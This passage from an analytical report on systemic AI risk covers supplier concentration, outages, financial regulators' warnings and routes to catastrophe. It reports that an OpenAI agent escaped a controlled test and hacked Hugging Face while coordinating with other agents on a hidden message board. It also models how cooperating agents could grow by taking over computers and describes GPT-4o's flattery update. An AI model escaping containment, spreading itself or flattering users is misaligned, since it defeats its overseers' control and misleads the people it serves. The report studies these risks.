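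The balance therefore depends partly on how often the shared information is wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that AI agents reduce pricing errors to a fifth of the usual level when their information is true and raise them to six times the usual level when it is false. The agents would then lower the average error as long as the information was false less than about 14% of the time. But the main danger is rare errors large enough to set off a wave of automated selling, which may leave a market worse off even if it is slightly more accurate on most days.

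## Dependence on a few AI suppliers

If a bank's fraud detection and a hospital's tool for summarising records depend on the same AI supplier, both can fail at the same time, even if their models share no errors and do not influence each other. *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026) examined this kind of dependence for the European Central Bank (ECB). It found that AI could expose financial firms to shared risks even when they used it for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026).

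### Why the market concentrates

A developer pays much of the cost of a leading model before anyone uses it. Suppose training costs $1 billion and serving each customer costs $20 a year. To cover its costs in the first year, a developer with 100 million customers needs $30 from each, but one with 10 million needs $120. The larger developer can charge less or spend more on its next model, and either will attract more customers. It also learns from customers' questions and corrections where its model fails, which a newcomer can't easily find out.

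Developers also need large numbers of advanced chips, which few companies can design or manufacture. Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026) describes arrangements in which cloud companies and chip designers invest in smaller AI firms, which then use the money to buy computing power or chips from those investors. Such deals add competitors among developers, but the new developers depend on the same suppliers as the existing ones.

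Customers who want to leave an AI supplier may have to rewrite their instructions to the model, repeat their safety tests and retrain staff. Raconteur, a business publication, argues that banks will find an AI supplier much harder to replace than ordinary software once they have built its models into their main work.

Recent changes in market share are some evidence against strong lock-in, although few existing customers seem to switch suppliers. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2025) that OpenAI's share of companies' spending on language models fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40%. But an earlier Menlo survey from 2025 found that only 11% of teams had changed supplier in the past year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from their existing supplier. New customers and growing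 budgets may explain much of the shift. The leading company can therefore change quickly even if most existing users stay with their supplier, and the market can remain concentrated throughout.

### How choice at one level can hide a shared supplier

A company that sells a hospital a tool for summarising records usually pays an AI developer for the model. The developer runs the model in data centres that often belong to a cloud company. The chips in those data centres come from a designer such as Nvidia, which relies on the Taiwanese company TSMC to make them.

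The figures below come from Menlo for models, Synergy Research Group for cloud computing, Epoch AI for chips and TrendForce for chip manufacturing. Market shares change quickly, so the date of each figure matters.

| Layer | Largest suppliers | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, by companies' spending | Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% | 2025 |
| Cloud computing of all kinds, by revenue | Amazon 29%, Microsoft 20%, Google 13% | Third quarter of 2025 |
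| AI chips, by computing power | Nvidia over 60% | Start of 2026 |
| Contract chip manufacturing, by revenue | TSMC about 70% | Mid-2025 |

The layers are not directly comparable, because the cloud figures include a lot of non-AI computing and the model figures leave out consumers.

If a hospital buys a second summarising tool as a backup, both tools may use the same model. Even models from two different developers may run in the same cloud. Switching from Nvidia's chips to Google's would still leave the hospital dependent on TSMC, which makes both. The hospital deals only with the companies that sell the tools, so it won't know which models, cloud providers and chipmakers the tools depend on unless those companies tell it.

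On 18 November 2025, many people could not reach ChatGPT or Claude. OpenAI and Anthropic are rivals, but both used Cloudflare, a company that carries web traffic and filters out attacks. According to Cloudflare, a database change duplicated entries in a file used by its bot-detection system. The file grew beyond a limit in Cloudflare's software, which then crashed. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours, but until then anyone who kept one chatbot's website as a backup for the other could have lost both.

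A developer can reduce this kind of risk by offering its model through several clouds, as Anthropic does with Claude. That helps customers only if they can move to another cloud quickly and find spare capacity there. It doesn't help if the service needs two clouds at once, for example one to check passwords and another to run the model, because a failure of either cloud stops the service.

### Measuring concentration

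Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of the suppliers' market shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

If four developers have shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the index is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same concentration, here about 3.3. If each customer uses only one supplier and all customers are the same size, the index is also the probability that two customers picked at random use the same supplier.

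Suppose the two largest developers run their models in one cloud, and the other two each use a separate cloud. The clouds' shares are then 70%, 20% and 10%, so the index is 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54, equivalent to about 1.9 equal suppliers. A regulator who calculated the index only for developers would think the market nearly twice as diverse as it is.

If each supplier is out of service a fraction p of the time, independently of the others, the share of customers without service averages p, however concentrated the market is. The variance of that share is p(1 − p)H, so it is proportional to the index. Concentration therefore doesn't change how much service the average customer loses, but it makes more customers lose service at the same time.

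Suppose p is 1% of days. If the four developers fail independently, more than half of all customers lose service on about one day in 5,000, or once every 14 years. If the failures come from the cloud providers instead, that many lose service on one day in 100.

Menlo's estimates give a concentration index of 0.28 to 0.29 for language models, equivalent to about 3.5 suppliers of equal size. US competition authorities regard a market above 0.18 as highly concentrated. The cloud figures give an index of about 0.15, equivalent to between six and seven equal suppliers, but a bank or hospital that can't move its data in time depends on a single supplier.

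### When many users lose service at once

The best-documented example of a faulty update involved ordinary software, which the security company CrowdStrike sent to computers running Windows on 19 July 2024. The small update expected 21 pieces of data but the program supplied only 20, so the program tried to read memory outside that data and crashed the computer. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines failed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and many hospitals and doctors' surgeries lost access to their systems. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the largest 500 US companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion.

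Those 8.5 million machines were less than 1% of all computers running Windows. A Herfindahl index based on the number of machines would not have revealed the risk, because it would have counted an airline's crew-scheduling computer the same as a laptop used for games. Measures of AI dependence could have the same flaw if they count users or spending without accounting for which activities would stop during an outage.

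CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the affected computers could not start, and staff had to repair them one at a time. Most leading AI models run in data centres, so a developer can usually replace a faulty version for everyone without touching customers' machines. But a faulty model may keep producing fluent answers, which makes the fault harder to notice than a crash. In the hospital example, the missing allergies could go unnoticed for much longer than 78 minutes.

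AI services have had large outages too, with milder consequences so far. On 10 June 2025, a routine update to the operating system on OpenAI's servers cut many of them off from the network. OpenAI reported that, at the worst point, about a third of ChatGPT requests and about a quarter of requests from other companies' products failed. On 20 October 2025, a fault in the system that directs traffic to an Amazon database made the AI search engine Perplexity unavailable. It also disrupted Lloyds Bank and the UK tax authority, whose only connection to Perplexity was using the same cloud.

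Customers who switch during an outage can overload the remaining suppliers. If the largest of the four developers in the earlier example fails, the other three have to serve all the customers instead of 60% of them, an increase of two-thirds. ChatGPT had an outage on the morning of 4 June 2024, and Claude and Perplexity had problems the same morning. The news site TechCrunch speculated that ChatGPT's users had overwhelmed them. AI chips are expensive, so few suppliers have a reason to keep enough of them idle to cover a rival's outage.

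#### The outages of November 2026

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. A network fault at the US aviation regulator also caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the government and the companies said they had no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the outages. Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage.

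A cluster like this can happen by chance. If large outages occur independently and average one a week, five or more will fall in the same week about once every five years. People also notice and report outages more readily after the first few. The events show how much disruption one large system can cause when it fails, but they aren't evidence that an AI supplier failed or that an AI system attacked anyone.

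Such outages may be indirectly linked to AI. Organisations are hurrying to fix security flaws that AI has found, and the head of US intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to this work. Two months earlier, The Straits Times' *AI-driven cyber risk is top concern for global financial stability* reported that regulators were concerned faster patching could cause operational problems if testing and recovery did not keep up. Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, adds that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also saw a danger for organisations that patch too slowly. If many organisations rush their updates in the same month, their failures can become correlated even if they share no supplier.

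### Losing access or paying more

An outage usually ends within hours, but a supplier can also withdraw its service permanently. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of the direct access to Claude for Windsurf, which made an AI coding tool. Windsurf said it had less than five days' notice. News reports at the time said that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, and an Anthropic co-founder said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf found some capacity through other companies that host Claude, so it stayed in business, though it was inconvenienced and lost some customers' goodwill. A customer with fewer engineers might have had more trouble adapting.

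Governments can also restrict access. The Straits Times reports that the US administration tightly controlled the release of Anthropic's Mythos model in 2026 and at one point limited it to US nationals. Raconteur reports that the British government's AI adviser called UK banks' restricted access to Mythos a wake-up call. Mythos can find security flaws, so banks without it may learn of their own weaknesses later than attackers do. But the banks did not lose a service they already depended on, so the case is better evidence of who controls access than of the effects of suddenly losing it.

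European supervisors are preparing for that possibility. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that they have asked banks what they would do if a cloud company or data centre became unavailable at short notice. It also reports that the Netherlands' top financial regulator has warned that AI will increase European lenders' exposure to systemic threats from foreign technology companies.

The cost of switching limits how much a supplier can overcharge. Suppose a hospital would have to spend $600,000 to move from its current AI service to an equally good one. If it plans three years ahead, the supplier can charge up to $200,000 a year more than its rivals before the hospital gains by leaving. The limit rises if the hospital builds the service into more of its work, and there is no such limit if no equally good rival exists.

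In August 2026, the credit rating agency Moody's warned that a few dominant AI suppliers could gain influence over the prices banks pay, according to Eastern Eye's *Why Moody's is warning banks not to become too dependent on AI*. OpenAI and Anthropic are under pressure to turn the huge sums invested in them into profits, which gives them a motive to raise prices. But Moody's noted that banks have experience negotiating technology contracts, control their own data and can use open models or several suppliers.

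So far there is little sign that customers are locked into high prices. In November 2024 Anthropic charged four times as much for a new version of its small Haiku model as for the old one, and said the price reflected the new model's greater intelligence. Customers could keep using the old version or switch to another supplier. Stanford's *AI Index Report* (2025) found that the price of matching GPT-3.5's score on one standard test fell about 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Prices could still rise, especially if suppliers are selling below cost to win customers, but the documented trend runs against Moody's concern.

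### One company's design choices

Suppliers can also influence their customers when nothing has failed. The developer decides what the model should refuse, how confident it should sound and what counts as a good answer, and those decisions affect the work of organisations that had no part in them. The way pymetrics scored online games, for example, affected applicants to 156 employers.

An older example is the sepsis model that Epic included in the records software it supplies to many US hospitals. The model warned doctors when a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong et al., 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis even though it raised alerts during 18% of all stays. Hospitals could choose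 the score that triggered an alert, but they could not change how the model calculated it. Epic disputed the findings, and results from one hospital system may not apply to others. But hundreds of hospitals were using the model, and few had published tests of their own.

With general-purpose models, such choices affect many sectors. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI later said that one of its changes, a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, may have weakened the signals that had kept flattery in check. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a trial had liked it. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

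About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. OpenAI began to withdraw the update after three days, and nobody has measured how many decisions it affected. The episode shows that one design choice can affect a very large number of users, and that ordinary testing can miss its effects. It is weaker evidence of harm, since flattery is easier to notice than a small bias in how a model assesses borrowers or summarises legal cases, and such a bias could last for years.

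### What financial authorities have warned about

Banks, insurers and their regulators have paid more attention to shared AI suppliers than most other sectors. They mostly agree on the mechanism but emphasise different triggers. Moody's is mainly concerned about an ordinary outage. InfoCom's *Moody’s* (2026) reports the company's warning that a model failure at a large provider could spread quickly among customers and across industries.

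Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, is more concerned about attacks. In *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (Bailey, 2026), sent on 31 August, he argued that the most advanced models could change the speed, scale and economics of cyberattacks. He wrote that this could damage confidence across markets, "especially due to highly concentrated third-party service providers" (quoted in *Bank of England governor warns advanced AI could pose risks*, Dayanc, 2026). Like the attack through a dominant model described in the first *International AI Safety Report*, this risk combines dangerous capabilities with shared dependence.

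Bailey asked firms and their technology suppliers to prepare for severe scenarios in which many firms are disrupted at once. According to Regulation Tomorrow (2026), that includes being able to rebuild critical systems and data from "bare metal", meaning machines with no software on them. The FSB (2026) press release also calls for governments to support the safe release of new models. According to the letter, many countries have no procedures for managing such releases.

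In the foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), its vice-president, Boris Vujčić, wrote that cyber threats and heavy reliance on "a small cluster of third-party providers" both increase operational risk. Vesti.bg's *ЕЦБ предупреди за опасни кибератаки с ИИ*, a Bulgarian report on a speech by Vujčić, describes how a fault or attack at a supplier that many institutions use could affect a large part of the financial system.

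Banks' exposure is harder to establish. The study for the ECB cites official figures showing that about 20% of EU businesses used at least one AI technology in 2025, 6.5 percentage points more than in 2024. Eastern Eye cites a UK parliamentary report that more than 75% of firms in the City of London, the country's financial centre, use AI. The two figures can't be compared directly because, as the ECB study cautions, such surveys use different definitions and questions. Neither figure shows how many firms use the same model or what they would have to stop doing without it.

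The ECB study also looked at Anthropic's data on how people use Claude. The share of task-related conversations in which people handed over the work, instead of working on it with the model, rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August. If the same is happening in banks, their staff may have less practice doing the work themselves when the service stops. But the data cover users of one chatbot, most of whom don't work in banks.

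These documents show that supervisors take the danger seriously, and they explain how it could arise. None describes a case in which an AI supplier's failure threatened the financial system. The ECB study calls for better data on AI use, since a supervisor can't calculate a Herfindahl index for banks' dependence on AI without knowing which models the banks use and which clouds those models run on.

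### Why debt-financed investment in AI is a separate risk

Central banks also worry about the money companies are borrowing to build data centres. People often discuss this together with dependence on AI services, but either can exist without the other. If customers pay less for AI than investors expected, share prices could fall and some data-centre owners could default on their loans, even if every AI service works perfectly. An outage can halt work at hospitals for a day without causing any defaults.

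The US Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* of November 2026 is mostly about the first of these. According to Schroeder (2026), in *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system*, the report found that companies had issued $680 billion of debt linked to advanced computing by October, already a fivefold increase on the whole of 2023. Such debt made up nearly a third of new borrowing by financially strong companies outside the financial sector, up from less than 6% three years earlier.

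Much of the commitment doesn't appear as debt. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, reports that the leases, contracts and guarantees of seven technology companies have grown faster than their debt. Mint gives a breakdown for the second quarter of 2026:

- more than $2 trillion in guarantees and contract commitments
- almost $1 trillion in leases that had not yet begun
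- less than $1 trillion in debt on the companies' balance sheets

EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) reports that large US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-centre developers, utilities and others involved in this financing. This figure measures what the banks could lose on loans and investments, not whether their own fraud detection would keep working during an outage. The Federal Reserve also said that, because of the guarantees, the largest technology companies might absorb losses that would otherwise reach the rest of the financial system, but that their own exposure could be much larger than their balance sheets suggest.

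The report's most quoted figure mixes the two risks. In a survey of market participants, 20 of only 23 respondents (87%) named AI as a threat to financial stability, up from 50% in the spring. Their answers covered cyberattacks, complicated financing and disappointing profits, so the figure is not evidence that they fear dependence on a few suppliers. The report does discuss AI in use when it warns that similar trading models could amplify volatility, the danger that Ross and colleagues simulated.

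Both risks arise together if a supplier runs out of money. A developer that can't pay for computing power may have to raise its prices, close its less profitable services or shut down, and customers would then lose access because of a financial problem. Investments between AI developers and cloud companies could also put several layers of a customer's supply chain in trouble at the same time. Bailey warned in his letter that such links could transmit shocks across markets and countries.

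### The case for large suppliers

Concentration has security benefits because a large supplier can afford specialist staff, constant monitoring and tests that a small hospital or bank cannot. The ECB makes this argument about euro zone banks. CNA's *Outsourcing is a bigger risk than scams for euro zone banks* (2026) quotes the ECB's observation that large providers "often have privileged access to highly cyber-capable frontier (AI) models" and know how to use them. The same analysis warns that most of these providers are outside the EU, which creates another dependency.

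A large supplier can also fix a flaw for everyone at once. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each run their own copy of a model with a security flaw, and every week half of the unpatched hospitals install the fix. After four weeks, about 60 hospitals remain exposed, and attackers can look for them. If the hospitals all use one hosted model, the supplier can protect all 1,000 in a single step. A supplier can also correct mistakes in a model's behaviour this way, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o for hundreds of millions of people within days.

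The ECB's incident figures give this view some support. Only around a fifth of the major cyber incidents that euro area banks reported between the start of 2025 and September 2026 began at outside providers. Malicious attacks made up a relatively small share, and most of those did little damage. But a count of incidents gives the same weight to a fault at one bank as to a fault at a supplier to fifty. To judge whether large suppliers make the system safer, supervisors would need to know how many banks each incident affected at once.

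A supplier can send a fault to all its customers through the same channel it uses to send fixes, as CrowdStrike did. A large supplier is also a more rewarding target, because one successful attack can reach all its customers. The Straits Times reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, from which many organisations download their models. Better security may make successful attacks rarer but no less damaging. Two banks face the same trade-off when they diversify into identical portfolios.

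A large supplier may still be the safer choice for a small organisation. A local bank that chooses a small AI company to stay independent could get weaker defences, and if that company rents its computers from Amazon or Microsoft, the bank will still go offline when the cloud does.

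## Whether systemic failures could become catastrophic

Society has recovered from every outage and price spiral described so far. To cause a catastrophe, a failure would have to stop essential services for much of a population for longer than people could manage without them. Humanity would never recover from an existential catastrophe. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) count three outcomes as existential: human extinction, a collapse that leaves no way to restore a viable civilisation, and a permanent loss of people's influence over the future.

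They describe catastrophe as the result of a chain of events in which a failure occurs and spreads, and attempts to stop it and recover from it both fail. Each step needs its own evidence. For example, proof that a shared fault can close most of a country's hospitals doesn't show that the hospitals would stay closed.

A catastrophe that requires many steps is usually unlikely. If a route has five steps, and each has a 30% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the chance of all five is about 0.2%. But a shared cause can make several steps likely together. If one fault disables a system, its backup and the tools for repairing both, each step might have an 80% chance, and the chance of all five rises to about 33%. Nobody has reliable figures for any of the routes below.

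### When essential services fail together

The most direct route starts with a sudden failure:

1. A fault or an attack disables the AI systems behind several essential services, such as hospitals, payments and water.
2. The backups fail too, because they share the fault or the supplier.
3. Staff can't do enough of the work by hand.
4. The failure outlasts stocks of medicine, fuel and food (the weakest step).
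5. For an existential catastrophe, the survivors must also be unable to rebuild.

The outages at shared suppliers show that many organisations can lose service at once, and that a backup may fail along with the system it protects. There is less evidence on whether staff could take over. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) describes how an organisation could lose that ability without noticing. AI produces plausible work, managers take this as proof that the organisation can still do the job, and they cut the human work that maintained its knowledge. This loss isn't automatic, because according to the same paper AI can also complement people's work in well-governed settings. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect people's skill at a task to start declining before AI can do it, because firms and workers have little reason to invest in a skill they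 think AI will soon replace.

Lost skills matter mainly because they make failures last longer. Suppose a fault stops 10,000 clinics, pharmacies and pumping stations. If 500 technicians can each repair four sites a day with AI diagnostic tools, they finish in five days. If the tools have failed too and each technician can repair only one site a day by hand, the work takes 20 days. A town with two weeks' supply of medicine would have enough in the first case but might run out in the second. Technicians would repair the most important sites first, so the real shortage would probably be smaller.

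The weakest step in the argument is still the claim that a failure would last long enough to be catastrophic. A software fault usually leaves pumps, power lines and hospital beds intact, and a supplier can often restore an earlier version. Attackers who destroyed equipment or kept returning could make a failure last much longer, but that would require dangerous capabilities as well as widespread dependence. Even then, extinction would not follow. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people live in scattered places and different circumstances, so some could probably adapt. The risk of systemic failure is therefore a reasonable basis for preparing for a deadly national emergency, but a much weaker one for expecting the end of civilisation.

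### When damage accumulates

Most discussion of existential risk from AI concerns a single sudden event, such as a system far more intelligent than people seizing control. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive hypothesis and contrasts it with an accumulative one. In the accumulative version, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until even a modest trigger can cause a collapse from which it can't recover.

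Kasirzadeh illustrates how systemic failures could become catastrophic with a thought experiment set in 2040. AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated recordings have made rational public debate almost impossible, and surveillance has eroded trust in governments. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. None of the earlier harms would have ended civilisation alone, but together they have removed much of what people would need to recover from the blackout.

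Whether damage builds up like this depends on how fast society repairs it. Suppose a society starts with 100 points of resilience, AI disruptions remove 10 points a year, and people restore 20% of whatever is missing each year. The loss levels off at 50 points, where a year's repairs equal a year's damage. If people restore only 8% a year, repairs wouldn't match the damage until the loss reached 125 points, which is more than the society has, so its resilience runs out after about 20 years. A steady stream of harms therefore exhausts resilience only if repair is too slow, and Kasirzadeh assumes that the capacity to correct harms shrinks as they accumulate.

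Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected. Kasirzadeh cites COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast a crisis can spread, but economies recovered from it, so it does not support the weakest step in the argument, from a worldwide breakdown to a permanent one.

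### When institutions stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues describe a way for people to lose control of their institutions while everything seems to work. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because they depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation.
2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in most of these roles.
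3. Competition pushes companies and governments to make the switch, and those that hold back lose ground.
4. Institutions that no longer need people pay less attention to what they want.
5. People fail to use their remaining influence to reverse the change (the weakest step).
6. The loss becomes permanent.

People visibly steer institutions through voting and consumer choice. Kulveit and colleagues think that institutions' dependence on people matters at least as much, though it is easy to overlook because every society has had it. They note that wages made up around 60% of US output for over a century, and that consumer spending accounts for about 70%. Companies have therefore needed people both as workers and as customers. Governments need soldiers and police, who can refuse to fire on a crowd, whereas an automated force might not refuse.

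The closest existing parallel is a state that lives on oil revenue instead of taxes. Such governments depend less on their citizens and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions that are already strong may survive when a government comes to depend less on its citizens.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people lose their share of control over the economy but may still grow richer. If the economy grew tenfold while the share that people control fell from nearly all of it to 20%, they would have about twice the resources they had before, and AI systems would direct the other 80%. This could feel like prosperity. In the absolute form, people can't meet their basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.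 *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models the absolute form as a short chain in which AI takes over paid work and people can no longer afford to live. It concludes that much of the protection would have to come from managing how society adopts AI and ensuring that people's needs are met.

A government could meet those needs by taxing AI profits and paying every citizen an income. Kulveit and colleagues object that citizens would then depend on the state for their income, while the state would no longer depend on them for taxes. Citizens would be safe only as long as the government stayed responsive to them, and it would have less reason to do so.

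The change might start with people who use AI rather than with AI that replaces them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, suggests that teams of people and AI assistants will compete with people working alone before fully autonomous agents do. If these teams win because they are more efficient but their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from what people want even though a person still approves it.

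Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, disputes the assumption that people would let this happen. Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. both rely on feedback that makes matters worse and leave out feedback that would slow the decline, such as organised opposition. Jedlička argues that people respond to what they expect AI to do to them, so they can form movements and demand new policies long before they lose their influence. But Jedlička also thinks the mere expectation of very advanced AI could set off a major social conflict. The critique's historical cases are analogies, so they can't show that opposition would succeed, but they are a good reason to doubt a smooth slide into powerlessness.

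### When separate crises make one another worse

A polycrisis is a set of crises that interact, so that together they do more harm than they would separately. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, builds a route to existential catastrophe from three claims:

- **Harms:** AI causes several distinct kinds of harm, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, accidents and unemployment.
- **Interaction:** these harms together are much worse than the sum of what each would do alone.
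- **Catastrophe:** the total is large enough to destroy humanity's long-term potential (the weakest step).

Limited emergency capacity is enough to produce such an interaction. Suppose a country's emergency services can handle 100 serious incidents a week. They could deal with 60 caused by a wave of cyberattacks one week and 60 caused by a faulty hospital model the next, but if both happened in the same week, 20 incidents would go without help. If disinformation also led people to ignore official instructions, and this cut capacity to 80, that number would double to 40.

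Bales suggests four ways harms from AI could reduce a society's capacity to respond. Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest that weakens the state. Repeated emergencies could use up money, staff and people's willingness to help, as the peaks of COVID-19 left British hospitals with little spare capacity. Rich people with private hospitals and gated homes might see little reason to act. Disinformation could make it harder to agree on what is wrong.

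From there, Bales sees three speculative paths to existential catastrophe. A few people, companies or countries could gain lasting control over everyone else. Competing institutions could hand over so many decisions to AI that nobody controls where society is going any more, which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear. Or a weakened society could fail to stop power-seeking AI systems that a healthy one would have stopped.

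Bales claims only that this route to catastrophe is plausible enough to deserve further study, not that a catastrophic polycrisis is more likely than not, or even that the risk is large enough to call for action. Bales also focuses on how things could go wrong and sets aside interactions that would help. A footnote concedes that a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation, which could reduce other harms from AI. If such responses are common, the combined harm could be less than the sum of the harms taken separately.

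### When enough agents cooperate

A failure could also start with AI agents that break into computers and use them to run more agents. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 had set up a message board inside the company's systems, where they shared their discoveries about security flaws. In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) ask when a group like this would grow and when it would die out. Their answer is theoretical, and they call the model a toy theory.

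In each period, the agents try to gain access to more computers. If N is the number of agents, then on average

change in N = N × (κ × p − μ)

Here p is the chance that the attempt succeeds, κ (kappa) is the number of new agents per existing agent after a success, and μ (mu) is the share of agents lost, for example because someone shuts them down. The group grows if p is greater than μ/κ and shrinks if p is smaller. When agents work separately, each one's chance of success does not depend on how many others there are, so a shrinking group can start growing only if its agents become more capable.

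Cooperation changes this because a larger group can search for weaknesses more thoroughly. Crawley and Tanaka treat hacking as a search through branching possibilities, in which each further level takes many times more work but solves a constant fraction of the remaining cases. If a group of N₀ agents succeeds with probability p₀, a group of N succeeds with probability

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × (N/N₀)^−β

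where β (beta) measures how much the agents gain from cooperating. In their example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time and need 20% to keep their numbers steady, so the group shrinks. With β at 0.035, each doubling of the group reduces its chance of failure by only about 2.4%. That small gain is still enough for a group of more than about 463 agents to grow, although no agent has become more capable. Ecologists know the same pattern in animals that survive better in groups, and call it the strong Allee effect.

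The threshold of 463 agents is very sensitive to β and is not a forecast. With the other numbers unchanged, halving β raises the threshold to about 13,400 agents, and doubling it lowers the threshold to about 86. No one has measured β for this kind of attack. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, but its published results on cybersecurity tasks only cover groups of up to 16 agents. Crawley and Tanaka say their model can't show whether any existing group is near a threshold.

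Growth without limit also depends on several assumptions:

- The agents never run short of computers to take over.
- The share of agents lost stays the same as the group grows.
- The useful work that the agents do together rises in proportion to their number.

The second assumption is the weakest, because a large group is easier to notice and defenders would try harder to remove it. If they removed agents 50% faster in the example, the threshold would rise from 463 to about 21,000. Even a group that kept growing would have to disable essential services and survive efforts to remove it before it caused a catastrophe.

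### Why people may have time to adapt

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did. A new model can reach the public in a day, but organisations need much longer to change how they work. Factories saw little gain from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and production. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study that found 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5–3.5% of all working hours.

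"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that adoption will be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous. It cites a review of about 50 uses of software to make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether they will commit a crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods. Regulators also learn from failures. After the flash crash of 2010, they introduced new circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too fast.

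The 2024 figures are out of date because far more people use AI now. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples also counts against their argument. They use Epic's sepsis model to show why hospitals have reason to be cautious, but hospitals were already using it widely when outside researchers found how many cases it missed.

Slow adoption protects better against gradual disempowerment than against a sudden failure of essential services, because it gives voters and regulators time to notice a loss of influence and respond. But a society can still come to depend on a technology it adopts slowly. Electricity spread slowly, and a month without it would now be disastrous almost anywhere. Yet rich countries have depended on electricity for about a century without such a disaster, largely because engineers and regulators learned to contain blackouts and repair the grid.

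In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, a more recent statement of this view, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly but think that people and organisations will set the pace of change. They describe existing institutions as a source of stability but in need of serious reform, and they call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Their position is therefore closer to that of Kasirzadeh and Bales than the phrase "normal technology" suggests. They all want societies that can absorb shocks, and differ mainly over how likely those societies are to have time to adapt.

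### What each side would expect to see

The two views lead to different expectations, some of which researchers could already check.

| | If catastrophe is a realistic prospect | If failures stay recoverable | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outages | They last longer and stop more essential services at once | They stay local, or people repair them quickly | Some very wide outages, mostly over within hours or days |
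| Manual skills | Staff cope worse each time a system fails | Staff can still run essential services by hand | Plausible arguments, but little measurement |
| Political influence | Governments respond less to citizens as they rely less on their work | Voters, unions and courts win limits on AI | Oil states offer a mixed parallel; no government yet lives mainly on taxes from AI |
| Several crises at once | One harm from AI makes other emergencies harder to manage | A visible failure leads to reforms that reduce other risks | COVID-19 strained health systems; the flash crash led to new trading rules |
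| Groups of agents | Larger groups gain computers faster than defenders can remove the agents | Detection and a shortage of computers stop the growth | A real attack by cooperating agents, but no measured threshold |

The evidence on ordinary failures favours the optimists, since people have repeatedly repaired them, usually quickly. It is a weaker guide to rare failures, which can follow many quiet years. The case for catastrophe rests mostly on reasons the future may differ from the past, such as people depending more on AI and losing the skills to work without it. If a country coped well with a single month-long failure, that would be better evidence for the optimists than a hundred failures that ended the same day, because short outages don't test how people manage once their supplies run out.

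## Why capability-based safety cases can miss systemic risks

Hardly any of the failures described so far required a model with unusual abilities. Yet to show that a model is safe to release, developers mainly test it for dangerous capabilities.

### The parts of a safety case

Safety cases spread through industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Companies there had mostly shown that their designs followed fixed rules, and critics objected that this didn't push them to think through everything that could go wrong. With a safety case, the company itself has to argue that its system is safe, and reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the company convinces them.

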